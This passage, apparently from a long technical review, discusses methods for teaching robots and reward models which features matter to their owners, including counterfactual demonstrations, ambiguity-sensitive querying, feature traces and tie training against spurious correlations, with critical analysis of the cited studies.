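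An earlier pilot with five other people tested whether people need the counterfactual. They each did five VIMA tasks without one, and nobody beat chance. Two listed too many features, because they didn't know which ones would affect the robot. Three listed too few, because they took the current scene for granted. In the task "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", for example, they named the goal's colour but not its shape, as if the goal would always be a pan.

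Peng and colleagues read this as a sign that people can't work out why a robot failed. However, they marked an answer as correct if it listed the features relevant to the task. That tests whether people can state a goal, which is a different skill from diagnosing a policy, so the pilot provides little evidence about diagnosis.

In Peng and colleagues' main study, participants watched the failed run, named the feature they thought had caused it, and said whether that feature should matter. Those who saw a counterfactual demonstration named the right feature significantly more often in all three environments (p < .001 in each). The gain was largest in VIMA, which had by far the most features to choose from.

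Peng and colleagues don't make clear who was compared with whom. They call the experiment between-subjects, which would mean that each person saw only one condition. But in the procedure they describe, participants answered questions after watching the failure, "next" saw the counterfactual, and then answered the same questions again. If that is what happened, the second answer also benefited from a second look at the task, and participants may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The count of 240 responses fits 20 people answering once for each of 12 tasks, but it also fits two answers per task if the team counted each pair as one. Under either design, the chi-squared test they used assumes that responses are independent, but each person gave several, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

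I would expect a large gain in any case, because the counterfactual contains the answer.

Participants who saw the counterfactual demonstration only had to compare two scenes and name the difference, which was already available to the robot because it made the edit. The result does show that people can follow a counterfactual demonstration, which they must do before they can judge whether the feature should matter. No group read a sentence such as "the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug" instead of watching the run, so the study can't show whether watching helps more than being told.

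For some tasks, the stated goal named the feature, as in "go to the blue object". The counterfactual then showed the agent succeeding with, say, a red object, and participants should have replied that this edit broke the goal. They did so 79 per cent of the time, and they answered differently when the goal left the feature open, so they weren't approving every edit. But about one answer in five was wrong, even though the experimenters had given participants the goal in words. Such mistakes train the robot to ignore something that matters. If people are equally accurate about irrelevant features, and half of the features that come up matter, then 21 per cent of the features the robot learns to ignore will be ones it should have kept.

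Finally, the team fine-tuned the agents on altered copies of a demonstration. They compared four ways of choosing which features to alter: at random, at the accuracy of people who saw only the failure, at the accuracy of people who saw the counterfactual, and with perfect knowledge. More accurate feedback produced better performance on new tasks. The design nearly guaranteed this ranking, because the team altered the correct feature as often as each group had identified it, and a random one otherwise, instead of using participants' individual answers. They also tested only changes in irrelevant features, so the tests could not detect the harm from ignoring a relevant one.

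The claim that the method saves effort is based on its needing fewer demonstrations. In the user study, a program supplied the demonstrations, so nobody measured how long an owner would take to give one. All the tests ran in simulation, and MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot* lists real robots as a next step.

### What the robot reacts to and what the owner cares about

In this method, the robot experiments on its own policy to find which feature changes its behaviour. It also has to ask its owner whether that feature should change its behaviour, because the answer depends on what she wants. Peng's (2023) master's thesis on the same method, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, similarly separates failures to infer what the user wants from failures to act correctly.

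| | The owner thinks the feature should matter | The owner thinks it should not |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reacts to it | The robot may need to learn a better reaction | The robot trains on varied copies |
| The robot ignores it | The search doesn't reveal it | Nothing needs fixing |

An objection to a side effect often concerns a feature the agent ignores. Suppose a dusting robot broke a vase because nothing in its training discouraged breaking vases. If the editor makes the vase blue or plastic, the robot follows the same path and knocks it over again. Replacing the vase with a chair might change the path, if the robot has learned to steer around chairs. That would help explain the robot's steering, but it wouldn't show whether the owner minded the breakage or the crash.

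Breakage and noise aren't even in the starting scene, which is the only thing the editor changes. They are results of what the robot did. To diagnose the objection, the robot has to edit the outcome, and the owner's verdict has to replace the match with her demonstration:

$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ (\text{number of features changed}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the owner accepts the edited outcome}.$$

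The solution is the smallest removal contrast that she accepts. Checking an edit now requires asking her a question instead of running a simulation, so the robot can't try every edit and needs the halving searches described earlier.

Counterfactual demonstrations become useful again once the robot has learned a penalty from its owner's objections. For example, a robot that has learned to penalize redness may refuse to dust a red cushion, so the owner shows it how. The search finds that the robot would have dusted a blue cushion the same way, and the robot asks her whether colour should matter. If she says no, that one question has shown that redness is a spurious correlate.

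The same penalty also lets the robot knock over blue vases, which is worse, and nobody will complain until one breaks. After learning to avoid the red vase, the robot could show the owner a simulated run in which the vase is blue and the robot knocks it over. Her objection would show that the penalty is on the wrong feature before the robot breaks anything else.

### Searching faster and editing real images

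Peng and colleagues searched exhaustively, but the number of possible edits grows quickly. With four objects in VIMA, each with 29 possible shapes and 81 colours, there are 432 ways to change one feature and about 79,000 ways to change two. They saved some work by checking whether an object's presence affected the agent before trying its colours and shapes, and suggested learning from earlier tasks which edits to try first. *RoboMD* (2024) replaces the exhaustive search with a learned model that looks for variations likely to make the robot fail. Retraining on all the failures selected this way gave 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for retraining on one.

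Another way to save time is to avoid running the robot in every edited scene. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, edit the images from a recorded demonstration and measure how far the robot's predicted action moves. They call this action drift:

$$d = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \big\lVert N(a_t^{\text{edited}}) - N(a_t^{\text{original}}) \big\rVert_2,$$

where T is the set of sampled moments and N puts the different parts of an action on a common scale. Their two simulated robots succeeded in 96 and 90 per cent of runs in ordinary scenes, but averaged only 30 and 32 per cent across 22 altered conditions, such as new lighting or extra objects. Retraining on 20 to 30 examples, chosen to cover different kinds of drift, worked much better than retraining on the same number of random ones.

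Action drift measures only how much an edit changes the robot's actions. D'urso and colleagues assume that their edits are irrelevant to the task, without asking users. They acknowledge that relevance can depend on the situation, since a shadow may be a distraction in one scene and a clue to an object's position in another. A robot that rightly slows down near a glass vase would also show high drift when an edit turns the vase into plastic.

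Engineers also can't assume that one robot's sensitivities apply to another. Changes in lighting cut the success rates of D'urso and colleagues' robots to 44 and 57 per cent, but the models in *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, still succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Those models were much more sensitive to the position of the wrist camera.

Having a scene editor was a strong assumption in 2023, but image generators have since made it more realistic. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses written instructions to edit photographs from a real robot's cameras, such as by adding a person close to the table. The generator produces four versions of each edit, and a second model that can process images picks the best or rejects them all. This catches some edits that change more than instructed, but it can't separate features that physically occur together.

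An edited photograph shows only the start of a run, and the robot can't act inside it. Majumdar and colleagues therefore predict failure from how unfamiliar the edited image is to the robot's own network. Over 500 trials on real hardware, in 12 altered conditions, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would lower the success rate much more than having a person stand nearby. The new height cut success from about 65 to 10 per cent. But the method doesn't produce a run for the owner to watch, so a full counterfactual demonstration still requires a simulator or something equivalent.

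The search also needs a good demonstration from the owner, because the robot's actions have to match it at every step. If she bumps the table herself, the robot may reject the right edit. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) addresses imperfect demonstrations, though it uses "counterfactual" to mean the actions a person may have intended but did not show.

### Features nobody listed, and features that matter only sometimes

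The 2023 method can only find causes that are on its list of features. It also treats each irrelevant feature as irrelevant for either one value or all values, so an owner can't express that they would accept a blue or green mug but not a red one.

Researchers can use a language model to judge which of many features matter instead of testing each one. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 reads a task description and judges whether each object type and colour is relevant. The robot then sees only the relevant objects. Eighteen people spent significantly less time correcting GPT-4's selection than writing their own, and the robots performed about equally well with the corrected and uncorrected versions. The method works only for features that are visible in a single scene and that people can put into words.

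Hiding everything else is risky when the concern is side effects. If the instruction is to throw away a can, nothing in it leads the model to include the laptop on the floor, so the robot can't learn to walk around it. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues go further with a system that recognises when a feature is missing and defines it without human input. This helps when nobody thought to list ownership as a feature, but the owner should still get to confirm that the new feature is the one she objects to.

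*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) addresses both the forgotten laptop and the all-or-nothing answers by comparing the person's behaviour across scenes. Suppose she carries a can straight across a shirt on the floor but walks around a drill, with the same instruction both times. The system gives GPT-4 the two scenes, tells it that her behaviour differed, and asks for possible reasons with a probability for each. If one reason, such as avoiding electronics, is much more probable than the others, the system uses it; otherwise it asks her.

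A person's reason for a choice can apply to only some values of a feature. Someone who wants a ripe tomato will accept a red or dark red one but not a green one, so colour is only partly relevant. In nine simulated tasks with hidden preferences of this kind, the method tended to do better than the methods it was compared with, and the difference was significant in four. A real four-legged robot learned to avoid a laptop after a person steered it around a drill.

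Twelve people also found it much less effortful and frustrating to answer the questions by describing a preference in a sentence than to correct a list of features. The robots that asked did better than those that guessed, although the researchers scored them against lists the same people had made by hand. The method needs a pair of demonstrations whose scenes differ in a way that separates the possible reasons for a person's behaviour. If every object the owner has walked around was both electronic and expensive, her behaviour fits either reason, and the robot needs to see what she does with a cheap calculator.

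## Asking for new demonstrations about one feature

The robot can ask the owner for a new demonstration that deals with one feature, rather than wait until she happens to walk past a cheap calculator, if it can work out which feature her earlier demonstrations left unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for this called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying.

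In one example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She keeps the cup upright in every demonstration, but its distance from a laptop varies. The robot then carries the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

### Not caring and not attending

She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy with the cup to steer around it properly. Merker and colleagues describe both cases with one formula. The probability that she demonstrates a run τ is

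$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i over the run and θ_i is its reward weight. The usual noisily rational model has one β for the whole choice. Here every feature has its own β_i, which measures how consistently she attends to it.

The formula contains β_i and θ_i only as a product. If she doesn't care about the laptop, θ_i is zero, and if she doesn't attend to it, β_i is zero. Her demonstrations look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help distinguish the two. Most methods assume that people attend equally to every feature, so they give a low weight to a feature that varies.

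Economists face the same problem in surveys that ask people to choose between options with several attributes. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement*, on valuing states of health, gives the same two reasons why people ignore an attribute: it doesn't matter to them, or they are simplifying a hard task. The two are easy to confuse. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, the estimated number of people ignoring attributes was far lower under a model that let the strength of preferences vary more freely. A simpler model had probably misclassified people with weak preferences as ignoring attributes. Economists usually have to settle this from answers they already have, but a robot can ask the person for new demonstrations.

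### Finding the neglected feature

Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying assumes that a feature varies little when the teacher controls it and a lot when she doesn't. The robot computes the variance of each feature across her demonstrations, but it needs a baseline for each feature to judge whether that variance is high. The appendix to *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes how the team simulated teachers for every possible subset of attended features, then repeatedly drew ten demonstrations and recorded the variances. This gives two distributions of variance for each feature, one for teachers who attended to it and one for teachers who ignored it.

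The robot then scores every set U of features that she may have neglected:

$$P(U \mid \sigma^2) \propto P(U)\prod_{i\in U}P(\sigma_i^2\mid\text{ignored})\prod_{i\notin U}P(\sigma_i^2\mid\text{attended}).$$

Suppose the observed variances have these relative likelihoods.

| Feature | If she attended to it | If she ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Cup upright | 6 | 1 |
| Height above the table | 4 | 1 |
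| Distance from a person | 3 | 1 |
| Distance from the laptop | 1 | 5 |

There are 16 possible sets. If all are equally likely beforehand, the set with only the laptop scores 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 360 out of 840, or 43 per cent. The next most likely set, laptop and person together, gets 14 per cent. The robot picks the most likely set and asks only about the laptop. But the sets that include the person add up to 25 per cent, which may justify a second question with hot coffee.

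The test can also misjudge a feature that could not vary during the demonstrations. If every cup was half full, fullness has no variance, and the robot could mistake that for careful control.

Before scoring anything, the robot removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance from an apple. It uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether a typical person would expect a clearly undesirable outcome if the robot ignored the feature, with instructions to answer no when in doubt. This avoids pointless questions, but it also means the robot assumes the user is indifferent to some features because a typical person would be. If an owner worries about one bowl because it was her grandmother's, the robot will never ask her about it. For side effects, the opposite default seems safer. Zhang and colleagues' agent, for example, leaves a feature alone until the user permits a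 change.

### What the robot does with the new demonstrations

The robot tells her that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on that distance. For the old demonstrations, it assumes a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else, and for the new ones it assumes the reverse. It then looks for the reward weights that make all the demonstrations together most probable.

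Suppose, for simplicity, that each run passes either near the laptop or far from it. She went far in five of ten old runs and in four of five new ones. A learner that treats all 15 runs alike counts nine far and six near, which gives distance a weight of ln(9/6), or 0.41. If the learner sets β for the laptop to zero in the old runs and one in the new runs, the weight is ln(4/1), or 1.39, more than three times as high. If she didn't care about the distance, the new runs would split about evenly too, and the weight would stay near zero.

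However, the new runs provide little information about any other feature, so the robot learns hardly anything about how she would weigh distance from the laptop against keeping the cup level when she can't have both.

Merker and colleagues first tried the method on simulated teachers, who gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the four features and then up to five more. A robot using the method recovered the true reward faster than robots that asked about random features. It kept this advantage when the team added four irrelevant objects, though the gain with two neglected features depended on which two. Teachers who ignored height above the table still produced good runs, because attending to the other three features happened to keep the cup low.

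The simulated teachers followed the same formula as the teachers that supplied the reference variances, which makes the neglected feature easier to find. Real people's attention may come and go during a single run, and Merker and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot represent this.

### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, 12 people taught a real robot arm by guiding it by hand. The researchers told every participant the four goals: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. Each participant taught the robot in three conditions. In one, the robot just asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried the mug the way it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

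In every condition, each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, which made 216 demonstrations in total. The team combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, as a share of the full range of true reward.

| Before asking, the robot | Change in reward | Tasks (of 24) where people said they emphasised the neglected feature | People who preferred this |
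|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 20 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 15 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 23 | 5 |

Only the demonstrations that followed an explanation improved the reward. The difference from each of the other conditions was significant (p < .001) but small, about 4 per cent of the range. People who had watched the robot emphasised the neglected feature less often than people who had seen nothing, so watching seems to have misled them about what was wrong.

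However, the team used the separate weighting only for the condition with explanations. Without it, the reward in that condition changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly. So most of the measured gain comes from the weighting, and the study doesn't establish that explanations made the demonstrations themselves more useful. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people where to focus, because what they attended to is otherwise unknown. That is a fair reason to give the explanation, but it is a different benefit from better teaching. With 12 participants, the study could also have missed a real difference.

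The explanations changed how people moved the arm. The average distance from the named object barely rose (for the laptop, from 0.378 without guidance to 0.380 with it). But participants became less consistent with one another on the features the robot hadn't mentioned, as one would expect if they had stopped concentrating on those features.

Participants also disagreed more about the named feature. When the robot asked about distance from a person, the spread between participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues found that people could reasonably read the request in two ways. Some showed a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than before, while others kept it as far away as they could. The reward is a weight times the distance, so a closer demonstration lowers the learner's estimate of how much the person cares about distance. An owner who demonstrates a safe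 distance could therefore teach the robot to come closer than that. "Show me the closest you would accept" would be a clearer request, but the learner would also need a reward that can represent a minimum distance.

Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and as many participants preferred watching the robot as preferred explanations. One who liked watching said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Another, who preferred no guidance, found that knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to show it.

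Two parts of the method remain untested on people. The explanation always named the right feature because the researchers supplied it, so nobody checked whether the variance of real demonstrations reveals which feature a person neglected. Participants had also heard that all four features mattered, so none could be truly indifferent to one. In the simulations, the teachers were indifferent only to the apple and the other irrelevant objects, which the language model was meant to filter out.

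Some owners won't care how close a home robot comes to an old laptop. If the robot asks such an owner for demonstrations that focus on the laptop, she may keep clear of it out of politeness, and the robot would learn a preference she doesn't have. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether the feature matters before requesting demonstrations. This is an ordinary feature query, and an owner who answers "no" wouldn't have to give those demonstrations.

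### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

In a second round of demonstrations, people have to repeat a task they have just found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot show a person pairs of runs, and she picks the one she prefers from each pair. The robot keeps what it learned about the features she attended to, starts over on the ones she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair for which her answer should tell it the most about the weights. Since nearly all its uncertainty is about the neglected features, it tends to pick runs that differ in them. A pair of identical runs scores zero on this measure, but not on the volume removed measure used by Basu and colleagues.

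In simulation, this starting point beat the unedited result of the demonstrations by 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten. In a study with 12 people, using this starting point and telling participants which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward, and doing both worked best. The researchers again stated the goals and named the right feature.

A robot can focus on one feature for too long. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few focused questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without having one named. The team suggests widening the focus as the robot learns, but hasn't yet tested when or how far to widen it.

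### Feature traces

All these requests assume that the robot already knows about the neglected feature. Suppose that it knows only about the cup's tilt and its height above the table, and the owner pushes the arm sideways to take it around the laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use the push to detect that a feature is missing. The robot estimates β, which measures how rational the push looks given the features it knows. A sideways push changes neither tilt nor height, so it seems like wasted effort and β is low. If β is below a set threshold, the robot asks the owner to teach it a new feature. A clumsy push can also produce a low β, so the robot will sometimes ask when nothing is missing.

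She teaches the feature with *feature traces*, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, she places the arm directly above it and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

A neural network learns to give each state s a feature value φ(s). Along a trace, each state should have a higher value than the ones after it. The network predicts the order of two states with the noisily rational choice model, using feature values in place of rewards. Training raises the predicted probability of the correct order for every pair of states in a trace. It also pushes the probability towards one half for any two starting states and any two end states, so that all traces run between the same high and low values. If a trace starts or ends somewhere between those values,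 the person can give a rating instead. One trace of 31 states supplies 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces supply 4,650, plus 90 ties, which is more than a person would have the patience to answer one by one.

The traces define the feature but don't show whether she likes it. To find out, the robot uses her original push. It adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then adjusts the weight according to how much the push changed the feature.

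Traces can contain spurious correlations, like any other examples. If a person always moves the arm away from the laptop by pushing it left, "further left" fits the traces as well as "further from the laptop" does. Moving the arm away in different directions separates the two, as the blue vases separated colour from breakage. Bobu and colleagues had a similar problem with the robot's own measurements. When they gave the network both positions and orientations, it learned spurious correlations between them, so they trained each feature on only one of the two. A designer can do this only if they know whether the missing feature depends on position or orientation.

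*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) reports that four traces from an expert teacher were enough for the method to learn a simple feature well, such as height above the table or distance from a laptop. A feature that discouraged passing over or between two objects needed many more. In three tasks with one feature missing, the reward learned with traces was closer to the true one than the reward from a network that learned the whole reward from full demonstrations. This held at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded states.

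Twelve people without experience of the method then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, their traces led to a better reward than an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. The advantage was no longer reliable when the robot had to build its whole reward from the novices' features. The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. It is still unclear whether people can work out for themselves what they were correcting and then trace it.

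### What each method asks of the owner

| Method | What she does | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual demonstration | Demonstrates once, then judges one feature | Whether the feature should matter |
| Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying | Repeats the task a few times with one feature in mind | How she wants the robot to handle that feature |
| Targeted comparisons | Chooses between runs in about ten pairs | Which run she prefers |
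| Feature traces | Makes up to ten or so short movements per simple feature | Which feature is missing, and where it is strong or weak |

Traces require the most understanding, but they can add a feature that nobody listed. The network can only learn features that depend on what the robot measures, which in these experiments meant the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, and the orientation of its hand, so no trace could teach it who owns a vase. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to find it cumbersome to teach features that change abruptly. Breakage is one of these, because the owner can't guide the arm smoothly from a shattered vase to a whole one. She could trace the distance from the vase instead, but this would teach the robot to keep away even from vases she wants it to dust.

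Ordinary demonstrations also can't show whether a careful owner minds the broken vase or the noise of the crash, because she never causes either. The robot would have to ask for a demonstration in a room where she can't easily avoid both risks, with a quiet route close to the vase and a noisy one well away from it. Her choice would show which risk she would rather take, though she may object to both.

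## Turning answers into a penalty that ignores the wrong features

An answer affects what the robot does only through its reward weights, and some answers narrow the weights down far more than others. Suppose the robot charges itself for two features, breakage B and a change of colour C, because one of its cleaning sprays bleaches glaze:

$$P = w_B B + w_C C.$$

The owner has objected once, when the robot bleached a vase and then broke it. She would rather have had the vase untouched, so $w_B + w_C > 0$. On a graph with the two weights as axes, this allows every point on one side of a line. The allowed points include a penalty almost entirely on colour, and even one that rewards the robot for breaking things, as long as the penalty for bleaching them outweighs the reward.

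The robot then asks about each feature separately. If she says that a broken vase is worse than an intact one, $w_B$ must be positive, which again only rules out weights on one side of a line. If she says that a bleached vase is just as good as the original, $w_C$ must be zero, so the weights must lie on the line $w_C = 0$.

| Weights on breakage and colour | Untouched beats bleached and broken | Broken is worse than intact | Bleached is as good as the original |
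|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 0.1 and 3.9 | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| −1 and 5 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Each independent tie removes a dimension in this way. With ten features, nine ties leave a single line of possible weights, and one strict preference shows which half of the line is correct. These answers don't determine whether the penalty for a broken vase should be 4 units or 400, which depends on how much of the task she would give up to avoid breaking it. Ties are also most informative when the outcomes differ in only one feature. If a bleached vase on the windowsill is as good as the original on its shelf, the robot learns only that the weights on colour and moving add up to zero. Both weights could be zero, or they could be 2 and −2.

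In practice, "just as good" means that any difference was too small for her to mention, so the robot should bring the weight close to zero without fixing it there. The noisily rational choice model has no answer for "equal" anyway. A simple way to include a tie is to enter it twice, once with each scene as the winner. If the reward model scores the scenes m apart, after multiplying by β, the average training loss is

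$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The average loss is 0.69 at m = 0. At m = 2, the loss is 0.13 on the entry that agrees with the model and 2.13 on the other, for an average of 1.13. Increasing m from 0 to 2 raises the loss on one entry more than it lowers the loss on the other, so training brings the two scores together. Varied copies of a demonstration have the same effect on a robot's actions, and Hwang and colleagues did something similar when they accounted for a stated reason and then pushed the remaining rewards to be equal.

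### Why ties help when more preferences don't

Moya and colleagues call this method tie training. They proved that preference training leaves weight on spurious correlates however many examples it has, and they propose tie training as a remedy. The proof assumes that changing a spurious correlate alone would never change anyone's preference, so it doesn't rely on judges being careless. The first training step still moves each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between winners and losers, so any feature that winners happen to have more of gains weight immediately.

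The harm that weight does depends on how much the correlate changes between training and use. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on 2,000 to 128,000 pairs and tested it with the correlations reversed. It chose correctly only about 25 per cent of the time, and adding data didn't help. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent with enough data.

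The robot whose camera misses one breakage in five learned from 100 comparisons, 90 of them with red vases, and ended up with twice as much weight on red as on breaking. Suppose the owner now adds that an intact red vase is just as good as an intact blue one. Such ties count red as preferred half the time, so they add nothing to the average differences μ, but they do add to the entry of Σ that records how much colour varies. Solving the same equation, with c set to 1 for the original comparisons, gives these weights.

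| Colour ties added to the 100 comparisons | Weight on breaking | Weight on red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The weight on breaking rises even though no tie involved a broken vase, because colour no longer accounts for part of the owner's preferences. Moya and colleagues found the same effect in linear models. With enough ties, the weights on the relevant features moved about four-fifths of the way to the values they would have had without spurious correlates.

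How far a spurious weight shrinks also depends on how different the tied options are. Let α be the share of ordinary preferences in the training data, λ the variance of the spurious features in those preferences, and σ² their variance in the ties. If all the spurious features vary equally and independently, the fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

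With 30 per cent ties and equal variances, up to 70 per cent of the weight can remain. If the variance is five times larger in the ties, the limit falls to 32 per cent. A tie between a red vase and a slightly darker red one therefore helps little.

### The hotel experiment

For their hotel test, in which irrelevant facts such as lobby size misled the model, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 5,000 ordinary preferences. To make each tie, they paired two hotels of nearly equal value and picked the winner at random. In the informative ties, one hotel, also chosen at random, got the best of every irrelevant fact, including the largest lobby and the newest building, and the other got the worst. In the uninformative ties, these facts varied with the hotels' value as they did in the ordinary data, so they differed little between the two hotels. Ties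 made up 30 per cent of the training pairs.

| Training data | Correct, correlations as in training | Correct, correlations removed | Correct, correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties had more training data than the model without them, which could explain some of the gain. It can't explain the ten-point difference between the two kinds of tie, because those models had equal amounts of data. In a separate series of runs, making just one pair in ten a tie raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 64 to about 76 per cent, and making half of the pairs ties raised it to 86.

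The model was still using the irrelevant facts, though. If it had stopped, it should have scored about the same on all three tests, but it lost nine points when the correlations disappeared. The reversed test is probably easier than the random one because its irrelevant facts get steadily worse as the hotels get better, so a small leftover weight on them narrows the gap between two hotels without changing which is ahead. When the facts vary at random, the same weight can change which of two similarly good hotels is ahead.

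### Which ties are worth asking for

An owner will answer only a limited number of questions, so the robot should look for the most useful ties. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) build on the fact that a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both options equally. In the selection method that needs less computation, they train a model on ordinary preferences, then pick the ties whose two options it scores furthest apart. On a new version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for 500 random ones. Even 300 chosen ties beat 750 random ones. In another task, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers, which usually contained more emojis in training. The gain there was smaller, from 59 to 68 per cent.

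Training on some ties can make the penalty worse. Suppose the robot's penalty wrongly adds 2 units for redness and subtracts 1 unit in the evening. The owner says that a red vase in the evening is as good as a blue one in the morning. The robot's penalties for the two differ by 1 unit, and training might close the gap by changing both weights equally, so that the penalty adds 1.5 units for redness and subtracts 1.5 in the evening. If the robot's scenes vary much more in time of day than in colour, irrelevant features now affect the penalty more than before. A tie between scenes that differ only in colour would have changed only the colour weight.

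The more compute-intensive rule in *Selective Tie Learning* estimates each tie's effect on the whole penalty. In linear models, it correctly predicted whether a tie would help or hurt 99.8 per cent of the time. But Moya and colleagues built these ties with a known edit, and they do not resolve how to construct reliable ones. For a robot, a large gap in scores between two scenes may also mean that one really is worse. The robot can use the rule to decide which pair to ask about, but it should not record a tie until the owner confirms it.

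### Judges who can't see the difference

Readers of the tie-training research have objected that judges may not recognise a true tie. Suppose the robot breaks a vase, glues it together and shows the owner a photograph. At a glance, the glued vase looks as good as an intact one, so she calls the two equal, and the robot learns that gluing makes up for breaking.

In reply, the researchers concede that tie training can't repair mistaken preferences. It is for a learner that draws the wrong lesson from accurate ones. It can still pass on the benefit of a closer look. If the owner examines both vases by hand before calling them equal, the tie reduces the weight on looking good in a photograph, though the robot won't learn about any flaw she misses. Making her pick a winner would be riskier, because an irrelevant feature can easily tip a choice between two things of almost equal value, and her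 answers would then put weight back on that feature.

A few false ties do limited damage. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 colour ties above, one vase has a crack that she missed but the camera caught, and that it is the red vase as often as the blue one. The weight on breaking is then 0.73 instead of 0.87, still twice what it was without ties. If all 100 ties include a cracked vase in this way, the weight falls to 0.30, which is worse than having no ties. In the linear experiments of Moya and colleagues, ties still worked when the relevant features differed slightly, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious ones. They don't know how large a mismatch the method can tolerate in general.

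### Contrasts written by a language model

People need time to judge contrasts, and someone has to make them first. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model for both tasks in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, trains reward models that score answers to questions.

Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with a preferred and a rejected answer and lists the attributes that should decide which is better. For a request to show two causes of global warming in a table, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It then rewrites the answers one attribute at a time, making the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better. To make the preferred answer less accurate, it changed a statement that greenhouse gases trap heat to say that they make the sky brighter. The reward model trains on each original answer paired with its rewrite,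 with the better version labeled as preferred.

Each of these contrasts is meant to change one feature of a text, but changing only one is hard. In the same example, the version meant only to be wordier also gained a sentence about sunlight that contradicts the one before it. The version meant only to be less clear is also less complete, because it no longer mentions that the gases trap heat.

Crome creates ties by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. Two answers about global warming are equally useless as replies to a question on another topic, even if they differ in length or layout, so the reward model should score them equally. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features. A robot can't use the same method to learn about side effects, because a broken vase still matters whether the robot was dusting or fetching a mug.

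Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping its own style, which is closer to what a robot could do with edited scenes. Every version of Crome with ties beat the version with only contrasts. Before training, the team discarded ties that an ordinary reward model already scored as nearly equal, for much the same reason as in *Selective Tie Learning*.

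Their theory explains why contrasts on relevant attributes should help even if nobody knows the irrelevant ones. It treats every attribute as either present or absent and assumes that a perfect edit reverses one relevant attribute without affecting any irrelevant one. An irrelevant attribute is then the same in both versions, so by itself it can't explain why one is better. With k relevant attributes, ℓ irrelevant ones and m edited pairs, the error in the learned weights is at most proportional to

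$$\frac{4}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}.$$

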